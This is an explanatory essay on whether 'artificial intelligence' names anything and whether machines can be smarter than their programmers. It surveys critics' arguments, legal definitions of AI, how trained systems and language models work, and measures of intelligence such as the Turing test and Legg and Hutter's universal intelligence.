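# "There Is No Such Thing as AI": Definitions of Intelligence and Whether Machines Can Be Smarter Than Their Programmers

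## What the argument says and the concepts it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the common name for computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as translating a letter, playing chess or answering a question in plain English. Some people who say "there is no such thing as AI" mean that the term does not refer to a definite kind of thing. Others mean that the systems are not intelligent, or that a program could never be more intelligent than the people who wrote it. The same writer often holds two or three of these views, although each needs its own argument.

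Linda McIver, an Australian computer scientist and former school teacher, wrote the essay *There's no such thing as Artificial Intelligence* for the Australian Data Science Education Institute in 2023. She argues that intelligence requires at least the ability to learn, adapt to new situations and create, and that each existing system can do only one task. She does not rule out artificial intelligence in the future, because brains are physical and people may one day learn to imitate them.

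In *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay for *The American Scholar*, Mark Halpern regards the computer as a machine for carrying out human thought that programmers have stored in it. Halpern, who joined IBM's programming research division in 1957, compares crediting a computer with thinking to supposing that there is an orchestra inside a CD player. He builds on the mathematician Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that a computing engine can do whatever people know how to order it to perform.

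The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2023) also writes that "there is no AI", but he means that the name refers to a new kind of collaboration among the people whose writing the programs recombine. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, praises Lanier's ideas as more prescient with age.

### Three claims and their arguments

The naming claim is about a word. It holds that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any definite kind of thing.

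1. A general term names a definite kind of thing only if the things it covers share some feature that sets them apart.
2. The things people call AI, from number-plate readers to chatbots, share no such feature.
3. So "artificial intelligence" names no definite kind of thing.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) provides support for the second premise when she argues that programs for protein folding, chess and translation are separate systems, each built for its purpose, even where they share components. People also associate "AI" with different technologies. The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology they first thought of when they heard "AI", and 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos and 3% search engines (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). This is weak support for the naming claim, because people asked for the first animal that comes to mind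 would also give different answers, even though "animal" is a good term.

The intelligence claim is that the systems called AI are not intelligent. McIver's version runs as follows.

1. Nothing is intelligent unless it can learn, adapt to new situations and create.
2. The systems called AI cannot do all of this.
3. So the systems called AI are not intelligent.

McIver supports the second premise with a list of failures. A system that finds lung cancer on scans cannot find pancreatic cancer. A few stickers on a stop sign can make a self-driving car misidentify it. A system meant to detect covid in lung scans had learned to detect which patients were lying down. Each case shows the limits of one system at one time, but the conclusion covers all systems, so anyone who argues this way has to examine the next generation as well.

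Nathan Beacom, in *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, avoids that burden by starting from a different premise. He says that intelligence requires understanding, and that a pocket calculator displaying the right digits has the symbol without the concept. In his view, a larger computer does more of the same. If Beacom is right, no new accomplishment by a machine could count against him, which makes his version harder to refute than McIver's but also much harder to test.

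The programmer claim holds that a program cannot be more intelligent than the people who wrote it. Chris Gousmett, a retired information manager, gives an unusually explicit argument for it in a column for the *Otago Daily Times*, *Is it possible that AI could outsmart humans?*

1. Whatever intelligence a program has, its designers had to design.
2. To design a given level of intelligence, a person must know what that level would be like, and nobody knows this of a level above their own.
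3. So no program can be more intelligent than its designers.

Robert J. Marks, director of the Walter Bradley Center, makes a version of Gousmett's argument about creativity instead of intelligence. In the Mind Matters interview *Sorry, AI can't do our thinking for us* (2019), he argues that writing a better program takes creativity, that a program has only the creativity its programmer put into it, and that programs will therefore never write successively smarter programs.

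Marks says that his calculator adds faster than he does, and Gousmett grants that a computer may find prime numbers faster than the cleverest human being. So neither denies that a machine can exceed its makers in a skill, meaning how well a system performs a given task, however it came to do so. Their claim is about intelligence in some fuller sense. Until a defender defines that sense, nobody can tell which achievements would refute the programmer claim and which are merely faster arithmetic.

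### Holding one claim without the others

Whether "AI" names a single kind of thing is a separate question from what a particular machine can do. "Weed" is not a botanical category, but bindweed still outgrows roses. Similarly, a person can agree with Bender that "AI" is one label for many unrelated machines and still accept that one of them, such as a chess program, beats everyone who worked on it. If that person measures intelligence at chess by results, the program is more intelligent at chess than its makers, whatever it is called.

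One can also accept the term "AI" and deny that the systems it names are intelligent. McIver herself gives the term a fairly definite use when she says people apply it to anything produced with techniques that came out of the quest for real AI. In that sense, AI plainly exists. Her essay argues for the intelligence claim, although its title sounds like the naming claim.

Steven Pemberton, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, holds in *There's no I in AI* (2025) that no present method of building AI yields true intelligence. Yet he says one advantage of programs that learn is that they may spot completely new things, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a program contains only what its author put there. Someone could also coherently take the reverse position, granting programs a modest intelligence but insisting that it always stays below that of the people who wrote them.

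If no machine could ever be intelligent, then no machine could be more intelligent than its programmer, and the programmer claim follows. Beacom's argument, if it is sound, has this consequence. McIver's does not, because it concerns the systems of her day and she allows that true AI may come. A defender of the programmer claim therefore needs either the claim that no machine could ever be intelligent or a separate argument such as Gousmett's.

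In practice, speakers move from one claim to another. Gousmett begins by saying that AI "as a distinct entity does not exist". He then says that it is a form of computation, an algorithm, that such a system makes no decisions beyond those its code provides for, and that it can never be more intelligent than its designers. The first claim is about what a term refers to, and the last is about the limits of every possible program. He connects the two by calling AI an algorithm.

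McIver draws a more modest conclusion. She starts by saying that there is no definitive test of intelligence, then finds that no existing system comes close to passing, and ends by inviting her readers to set straight anyone who panics about computers becoming more intelligent than people. The failures she lists concern existing systems. Her reassurance depends on her forecast that true AI is not imminent, which a list of what systems could not do in 2023 only weakly supports.

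### Rules and training

An algorithm is a finite procedure of exact steps for carrying out a task. In long division, one of Halpern's examples, a child who follows the steps gets the right answer without knowing why the method works. A program is an algorithm written in a form that a computer can execute. One algorithm can be written as many programs, so the code for long division in a pocket calculator may look nothing like the code for it in a spreadsheet.

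A programmer can write a spam filter as a set of rules. One rule might move an email to the junk folder if it contains the word "lottery" and the sender is not in the address book. A person thought of every test in such a filter. When spammers start spelling the word with a zero in place of the "o", their email gets through until somebody writes another rule.

The alternative is machine learning, a family of methods in which a program uses data or feedback to adjust its own stored numbers. Suppose the programmer writes a spam filter with just two instructions. The filter adds up the numbers stored for a message's words and calls the message spam if the total is above zero. After a mistake, it adds 1 to the number for each word of a spam message it let through, or subtracts 1 from the number for each word of an honest message it blocked. All the numbers start at zero, and the programmer supplies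 some messages that people have already labelled.

The first message is "claim your prize now", labelled "spam". Its total is zero, so the filter wrongly lets it through, and the four words go up to 1 each. The second is "your meeting is now at four", labelled "honest". "Your" and "now" bring its total to 2, so the filter wrongly blocks it, and every word in it goes down by 1. "Your" and "now" are now back at zero, "meeting" is at −1, and "claim" and "prize" are still at 1. The filter then receives "claim a prize", which was not among the labelled examples. The total is 2, so the filter correctly calls it spam.

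Training is the phase in which the numbers change. These numbers are the parameters, the adjustable values that, together with the code, determine what the system does. The code and trained parameters together make up the model. The filter's success on "claim a prize" is a small example of generalisation, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A filter trained on two examples is still a bad one, and this one would block a colleague's note about a school prize. The programmer wrote the instructions for adding up the numbers and correcting them, but the values that make "prize" suspicious and "now" harmless came from the labelled mail. The same code trained on a lottery company's mail would end up with different values.

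Both filters are entirely algorithms, so Gousmett's description is true of both, but they differ in who settled the details. The first premise of his argument, that designers had to design whatever intelligence a program has, fits the rule-based filter very well. It fits the trained filter only if writing the correction procedure counts as designing everything the procedure later produces. Halpern, who describes training in his essay, expects trained programs to look like ordinary software once investigators understand how they work.

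Pemberton draws the same contrast with noughts and crosses. The game has 765 legal positions if boards that are rotations or reflections of each other count as one. In one version of the program, a person records the move to make in each position, and the program looks it up. This is a lookup table, a stored list that gives an output for every possible input, and its play can be no better than the judgment of the person who filled it in.

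In another version, the program links each position to those that can follow it, gives every link a starting weight of zero, and plays many random games against itself. After each win, it adds 1 to the links the winner took and subtracts 1 from the links the loser took. It then plays human opponents by choosing the link with the highest weight. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and changes its parameters to score higher. Training a system against itself or an earlier version of itself is called self-play.

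Pemberton did not tell the learning program which opening was best. When he wrote in the fact that all four corners are equivalent, the program learned to open in a corner, which he considers the stronger move. Without that fact, it learned to open in the centre, because its wins from corner openings were split among four squares. A trained system's play can thus depend a good deal on what its programmer wrote in and still include moves that the programmer never specified.

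### Language models and the picture of a script

A language model is a model trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Pemberton built a toy version from the first chapter of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, which is some 7,000 words long. When his program picked letters only by how common they are, it produced gibberish. When it took account of which letters tend to follow which, the output improved as it considered longer strings. At six characters, nearly every word was English, though the program had no dictionary. Part of that success is copying, because many six-character strings occur only once in so short a text and therefore have only one continuation.

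Large language models are much larger and use layers of adjustable parameters instead of a table of letter counts. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes. To answer a question, such a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the question and whatever it has written so far, adds that token, and repeats until it predicts a stop. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) acknowledges that these models reproduce some of their training text word for word, but still counts "they just memorize" among the misconceptions.

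Learning to predict text is only the first stage in making a chatbot. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, separates pre-training on large text collections from post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour. It cites an experiment in which people preferred the answers of a smaller model trained with human feedback to those of the much larger GPT-3. The smaller model learned from people's ratings of its answers, but nobody wrote the answers it would later give.

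Much of the public imagines something else. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the full dataset. These were the most common answers to two of its questions:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What is AI doing when it responds to a prompt? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
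| | Guessing the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% |
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |

The claim that a machine cannot be smarter than its programmers seems plausible if we picture the machine as following a script. If a chatbot recites prewritten lines, somebody wrote each line, and it is hard to see how the chatbot could be smarter than the writers. Picturing a chatbot as looking up answers in a database supports nearly the same conclusion, because somebody had to enter the answers. About two-thirds of the poll's respondents chose one of these two pictures. The poll did not ask whether a machine could be smarter than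 its programmers, so it cannot show how many people base the claim on either picture.

Using the systems does little to correct this misunderstanding. Mishra found that 27% of regular users chose word prediction and 44% chose the database. Many people also don't know the vocabulary. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of those who use AI daily, knew what "LLM" (large language model) stands for.

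Some of the 45% who chose the database may have been thinking of a real feature, since many chatbots can now search the web before they reply. A quiz in *PatchLens* (2026), a work on explaining language models to non-experts, allows for this by specifying a chatbot that cannot search the web or use other lookup tools, and then treats "looked up the answer in an internal database" as a wrong answer. Even when a chatbot does search, it normally composes its reply token by token from what it has found, so "the exact answer in a database" is still a poor description of how it produces its sentences.

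## Does "artificial intelligence" name anything?

Bender makes the fullest case for the naming claim in an encyclopedia article that Oxford University Press put online in June 2026. Much of the article is history, but it contains an argument with four premises.

1. The term began as a label on a grant application for work on a mixed set of problems.
2. People now apply it to unrelated technologies, each built for its own purpose.
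3. General definitions of it rely on human intelligence, which is itself ill-defined, or on a vague similarity to people.
4. People keep taking the term over to mean different things.
5. So it refers to no coherent set of technologies.

John McCarthy wrote the application in 1955 with fellow scientists Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, to fund a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College the next year. Their planned topics included programming languages, artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves. According to Bender, they needed a name for all this that would appeal to funders and distinguish the project from cybernetics, a neighbouring field associated with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Some early researchers disliked "artificial intelligence" and preferred "complex information processing", according to the essay *Artificial Intelligence?* on Oxford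 University Press's blog.

A name can begin as advertising and still refer to something. According to the Icelandic sagas, Erik the Red chose the name Greenland to attract settlers, and Greenland is a real island. The history of "artificial intelligence" does show, however, that the field's founders had no single technology in mind, so the term did not originally stand for one thing.

Bender adds chatbots and systems that transcribe speech or match photographs of the same face to the protein, chess and translation programs mentioned earlier. She argues that selling them under one name suggests that a single technology does all of this, and such a technology would seem able to learn as flexibly as a person. Most of them are separate systems, though a single large language model can now both translate and chat.

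Bender asks whether a system counts as AI if it can do something that previously only people could do, or only if it can do anything people can do. A pocket calculator would meet the lower standard, and no existing machine clearly meets the higher one. Samuel (2026), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence!*, says the field still lacks common definitions despite many efforts, and is collecting new ones from more than 100 scholars and practitioners.

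### Loose terms that still refer

Bender concludes that AI is not a coherent set of technologies. The slogan "there is no such thing as AI" goes further, because a term can cover a mixed collection and still refer to the things in it. Aspirin, insulin and vaccines work in quite different ways, but "medicine" still refers to all of them because people group them by what they are for.

Vagueness does not stop a term from naming something either. People may disagree about whether a child's scooter is a vehicle or a vitamin pill is a medicine, but they agree about lorries and insulin. An ambiguous term can also name real things, as "bank" names both a lender and the side of a river. If people use "AI" to mean different things, the remedy is to say which one they mean. Bender similarly warns that discussing AI without a working definition risks incoherence.

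Someone who holds that "artificial intelligence" names nothing can answer that vehicles at least share a function, while a protein predictor and a chatbot do not. Wired's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (2020) contrasts the term with "nanotechnology", which classifies technologies by an objective measure of scale. No comparable measure separates AI from other software.

But the things a term covers need not share a single feature. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, calls AI a "family resemblance" concept, an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein's example was games. Chess, football and patience have no single feature that makes them all games, but each resembles some of the others, as members of a family do. Sinha adds that the legal scholar Daniel Solove has analysed privacy in the same way, as a cluster of distinct protections. If a "definite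 kind of thing" requires a feature that every member shares, then "game" and "privacy" don't name one either, yet people still play games and courts still protect privacy.

Bender also grants that "artificial intelligence" names a research field. The field has held the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence since 1969, and it has its own journals and recognisable problems, such as image processing, planning and theorem proving. McIver uses "AI system" to mean roughly any system built with the field's techniques, but that definition also covers a great deal of ordinary software. While developing a programming language for AI research, McCarthy devised a way for programs to clear away data they no longer need. Many everyday programs now rely on methods of that kind, but hardly anyone would call them AI for that reason.

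The argument therefore supports a modest form of the naming claim, which is that "AI" has no sharp boundary and the systems it covers are not a natural group in the way that mammals are. It gives much less support to the idea that the term refers to nothing.

### AI as an ideology and as a relation

Some critics think "AI" should be defined by its social or political role rather than by its machinery. Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, argues that the usual definitions stress technical properties and neglect the technology's social purpose. Ali Alkhatib, whose 2024 essay Bender discusses, says AI is best understood as "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and towards centralised structures of power. *Creating certainty where there is none*, by Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, similarly treats AI as a political concept that mobilises people,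 and examines how influential technology commentators talk about it.

One of Bender's examples illustrates Alkhatib's point. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a government chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders. He said the aim was to avoid corruption. Bender replies that awarding tenders probably requires judgment, and that officials who accept the chatbot's output as the decision are avoiding a duty voters gave them. On Alkhatib's view, this transfer of authority matters much more than how Diella works.

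People do use talk of AI to justify handing decisions to machines, and "ideology" is a reasonable word for the beliefs behind that talk, but it is less convincing as an account of what "AI" refers to. People call a chess program on a home laptop AI, though it takes authority from nobody. Taking authority away from individuals also isn't enough to earn the name, since nobody calls the paper form with which a distant ministry refuses someone a benefit AI. An ideology also has to be about something, and a critic who says that officials trust AI too much still needs a word for the thing they trust.

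Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, offers a definition that keeps the machines but looks at them together with their users. For Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, AI is a relationship between technology and people in which an artefact appears to perform some human cognitive labour. The definition has two steps. One asks whether the artefact stands in such a relationship at all. An electronic calculator does, because without it someone would have to do the sum. The other asks what the relationship does to the person's abilities, and Guest distinguishes three outcomes:

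- Enhancement is beneficial. People who learn to use an abacus get better at mental arithmetic.
- Replacement is neutral. An adult who can already add loses little by using a calculator.
- Displacement is harmful. A child who uses a calculator before learning to add may never learn. Guest puts language models that write essays in this group too, partly because of the human labour they conceal.

The same calculator falls under different headings for the adult and the child, so on this definition, what sort of AI a machine is depends on who is using it and for what. This makes the definition useful to a teacher deciding what to allow in a classroom. It also makes AI very common. Guest counts the alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-upper", a person paid to wake workers in the morning.

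Guest chooses this breadth deliberately and calls the opening step "full-blown deflation". As a result, her definition no longer makes the distinction most people want when they ask whether something is AI. But it does refute the strongest form of the claim that "AI" names nothing, since on her account the term refers to many things that plainly exist.

### Definitions that try to fix the term

The Dartmouth application contained something close to a definition. McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that any feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. *Marking the lines of AI* treats this conjecture as the basis for defining a discipline that describes features of intelligence precisely enough for machines to simulate them. Bender objects that calling the statement a conjecture let its writers avoid defining its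 terms or supporting it. She is right that it leaves "intelligence" undefined, but researchers can organise a field around an unproved conjecture if they know what would count as progress.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed three criteria in 2024, which Bender quotes. Put as questions, they are:

- Would a person need creative effort or training to perform the task?
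- Did the developer specify the system's behaviour directly in code, or did the behaviour emerge indirectly, for example from learning from examples or searching a database?
- Does the system make decisions more or less autonomously, with some flexibility and ability to adapt to its environment?

The question about code largely matches the distinction between a spam filter made of hand-written rules and one that adjusts its own numbers. Alkhatib objects that all this defines AI by technical details, when what matters is how people use the systems and what happens to the people affected by them.

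Lawmakers need a definition that companies can use to determine whether a rule applies to them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition in 2023. The revised version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD adds that systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after release.

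Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act is nearly identical, except that it includes autonomy and adaptiveness in the main sentence. It says only that a system "may" adapt after deployment, so a model whose parameters no longer change still qualifies. Neither definition mentions human intelligence, so both are exceptions to Bender's claim about general definitions. Both rely mainly on the word "infers."

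In February 2025 the European Commission approved draft guidelines on how to read Article 3(1), which it adopted that July as the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). In them the Commission treats the capacity to infer as essential to an AI system and says that two families of techniques provide it. One is machine learning, and the other works from knowledge that people have encoded, as in early medical programs that drew conclusions about a patient's symptoms from rules supplied by doctors.

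The Commission then lists software that falls outside the definition. It excludes ordinary spreadsheets and database searches because they follow fixed instructions. It also excludes a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's temperatures, and a chess program that relies on classical search and a hand-written scoring formula. Linear and logistic regression, two long-established statistical methods, fall outside the definition when people use them to speed up or approximate standard calculations.

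These examples are hard to reduce to a consistent rule. The Commission includes "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI, yet it excludes the chess program, which works by searching. It gives medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI but later refers to some of them as non-AI. The day after the Commission approved the draft, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the guidance had failed to make the definition clear. The Commission itself says that nobody can draw up a complete list of which systems are or aren't AI, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

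Courts already face the question of what counts as AI. In November 2024, a court in Sofia referred a case to the EU's Court of Justice about a man who had not paid his telephone bills. He argued that the company's automatic method of calculating fees was a decision-making system subject to the AI Act (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

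The EU has since amended the Act but did not change the definition in Article 3(1). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postpones the duties on high-risk systems and bans systems that generate certain sexual images, among other changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke marked the changes on the text of the Act in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows none to Article 3(1). The changes to the list of definitions concern such matters as what counts as a safety component or a small company.

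### Four machines, five definitions

Suppose we apply these definitions to a thermostat that switches the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature, a spreadsheet that adds up columns of figures, and a language model of the kind behind today's chatbots.

The chess engine uses a method called minimax. A person wrote all of its rules, and no part of it learns from data. It looks several moves ahead and scores each position it could reach with a formula, which might give nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the engine, so it plays the move whose worst outcome is the least bad.

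The Commission names ordinary spreadsheets, minimax chess programs and language models in its guidelines, and Guest discusses thermostats and language models. The other verdicts come from applying the wording of each definition.

| Definition | Thermostat | Spreadsheet | Chess engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth conjecture | Doubtful | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
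| OECD, wording alone | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| EU Article 3(1) with the guidelines | No | No | No | Yes |
| Guest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a thermostat or a spreadsheet counts as AI under the OECD's definition depends on how broadly one reads "infers." If the word means only that a machine gets an output from an input, the thermostat infers that the room needs heating. Most people would want it to mean more than that, but the OECD does not specify how much more. McCarthy himself argued in 1979 that a thermostat can be said to have beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. A spreadsheet does arithmetic, which counts as a feature of intelligence if the things schoolchildren have to learn count.

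Officials have run into this problem. In 2017, New York's city council created a task force to examine the city's use of "automated decision systems". A city agency objected that the task force's definition was so broad it might include spreadsheet formulas. O'Shaughnessy (2022) writes in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* that the task force spent much of its effort on what the term covered and greatly reduced its ambitions.

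The definitions disagree more about the chess engine. It fits the Dartmouth conjecture better than anything else in the table, because a programmer has described one part of thinking, looking ahead, precisely enough for a machine to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor's question about code has a mixed answer. The programmer wrote the scoring formula and the search procedure, but the search produces the move, which the programmer may not have foreseen. The Commission excludes the engine because it does not learn from data.

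The language model meets every definition, although it fits the Dartmouth conjecture awkwardly. Under the conjecture, someone first describes a feature of intelligence and a machine then simulates it. The model acquired the ability to write a letter of complaint through training, without anyone giving it a precise description of how to do so.

Alkhatib's definition is not in the table because it can't be applied to a machine in isolation. Under this definition, a thermostat that a tenant sets would not count as AI, but one that a landlord controls from another city might.

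These definitions agree on a central case and disagree about the borders, as definitions of a vague word usually do. Bender could reply that the agreement only shows that "language model" names something, and that people should use the narrower term. That is good advice for most purposes, because someone who asks whether AI can be more intelligent than its programmers will get a clearer answer by asking about a particular chess engine or language model. But it does not show that "artificial intelligence" names nothing.

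### The AI effect

Researchers have long complained that people stop calling something AI once it works, a habit known as the AI effect. Martha Pollack, an AI researcher who later became president of Cornell University, said that as soon as researchers solve a problem, people see the solution as just another computer system. Chess is the standard example. It was a central problem for the field's founders, but the European Commission now gives a classical chess program as an example of software that is not AI.

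The Commission has written a version of this habit into its guidelines. To explain why it excludes some established statistical methods, it treats many years of consolidated use as one sign that a system does only "basic data processing." If regulators took this literally, a method could stop counting as AI because people had used it for long enough.

The computer scientist Larry Tesler is often quoted as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, but he said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version defines the term "AI" so that it could never apply to an existing machine, which would make the claim that there is no such thing as AI true by definition. Tesler was talking about intelligence, and describing people who treat it as uniquely human and therefore conclude, whenever a machine manages a task, that the task did not need intelligence.

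In the Pew survey, the technology that came to mind most often was the chatbot, an existing product that hundreds of millions of people have used. People therefore do not use "AI" in the way the popular version says. What the term refers to can change over time, as with "high technology", but it still refers to something at each moment. "High technology" covered the fax machine in 1980 and doesn't now, yet it referred to actual devices in both periods.

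The AI effect therefore helps explain why the naming claim is attractive, but gives it little support. If solved problems keep leaving the category, it contains only recent successes and unsolved problems at any time, and so looks incoherent and rather disappointing. The effect also distorts the record, because people who say that AI has been failing since 1955 usually no longer count chess, route planning and the reading of handwritten postcodes as AI.

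Withdrawing the name "AI" is sometimes reasonable, though. People learned from strong chess programs that deep search and a decent scoring formula are enough to play well, which made chess a worse test of general ability than they had reasonably believed. A person who then says "that isn't really AI" may be correcting the mistaken assumption that playing chess well requires a broad ability to think. To tell this apart from moving the goalposts, we would have to know what the person counted as a fair test before a machine passed it.

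Use of the term "AI" has also depended on funding. Funders in the United States and Britain cut back after critical reports in 1966 and 1973. Bender notes that during such "AI winters" research on problems like speech and translation continued, often without the AI label. The label returned when it helped to attract investment, which supports her view that the term is partly marketing.

In a September 2026 address to the United Nations General Assembly, President Trump argued for calling the most advanced AI "super intelligence", a term that Sinha points out was already in use. The new term would cover less than "AI" does, since it would leave out spam filters and chess engines, but people would still need a rule for deciding which systems are advanced enough. It would also make the dispute over the word "intelligence" worse, because someone who doubts that a chatbot is intelligent is unlikely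 to accept that it is super intelligent.

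## Intelligence defined by performance and by learning

Even if people agree on which systems count as AI, they still need a standard for judging whether those systems are intelligent, and it must be one that a machine could meet or fail. Researchers have proposed several, some based only on how well a system performs and others on how efficiently it learns.

### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. He thought that defining "think" by its normal use would turn the matter into an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often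 if a machine took the man's place. In what most researchers now regard as the standard version, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

Typed conversation can cover almost any subject, from sonnets to chess, and it hides what the machine looks like. Turing saw that the game might still be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and fail only because it imitates people badly.

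In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing also wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person may call an object intelligent while another, who has worked out the rules of its behaviour, does not. This anticipates the AI effect. People who stop calling a machine intelligent once they know how it works would also have to stop calling humans intelligent if the brain were fully explained.

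For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. In each round, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. The programs were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. Some of the models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others received a "persona" prompt with instructions to write like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and doesn't know much about the world.

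| Program | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Random guessing would pick the program half the time. Interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people it was up against. This test is harder than the one in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), where the interrogator talked to a single partner. There, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and actual humans to be human 67% of the time.

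Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, which means the machine would fool interrogators at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 met that threshold even without the persona, fooling interrogators 36% of the time, some 25 years later than Turing predicted. The threshold was not very high, since ELIZA fooled interrogators 23% of the time.

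The transcripts also show that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, and in only 12% asked the kind of question about knowledge or reasoning that Turing had in mind. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a partner was human. The persona prompt helped GPT-4.5 partly by making it seem to know less, which is an odd thing for an intelligence test to reward. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game directly tests how humanlike a system is, and that this is at most one piece of evidence about its intelligence.

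### Success across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition that would apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots without needing a human judge. They condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then expressed it mathematically.

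An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in. In each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. Guessing one head every time is the best plan with fair coins, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

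The formula for an agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect, on average, in environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
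- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print it, while a long random string has a high K.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.
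- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of all its results.

Suppose only two environments exist, a simple one with K = 2 and a more complicated one with K = 5. Agent A does very well in the simple environment and badly in the complicated one. Agent B is mediocre in the simple environment and very good in the complicated one.

| Environment | Weight | A's expected reward | A's weighted result | B's expected reward | B's weighted result |
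|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| K = 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.028 |
| Sum | | | 0.228 | | 0.153 |

A comes out as more intelligent, although B's plain average is higher (0.7 against 0.5). Legg and Hutter chose the weights so that agents gain from using Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best bet. When an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that produces the same four numbers and then 58, but nobody would give a candidate credit for answering 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

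The measure gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, a very low score. Chess is a fairly complicated environment, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in other environments. A crude program that only keeps a table of which action has earned a reward after which observation would score higher, because it gains a little in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how well a person would do. Human brains are specialised for human senses, so some learning programs might score nearly as well.

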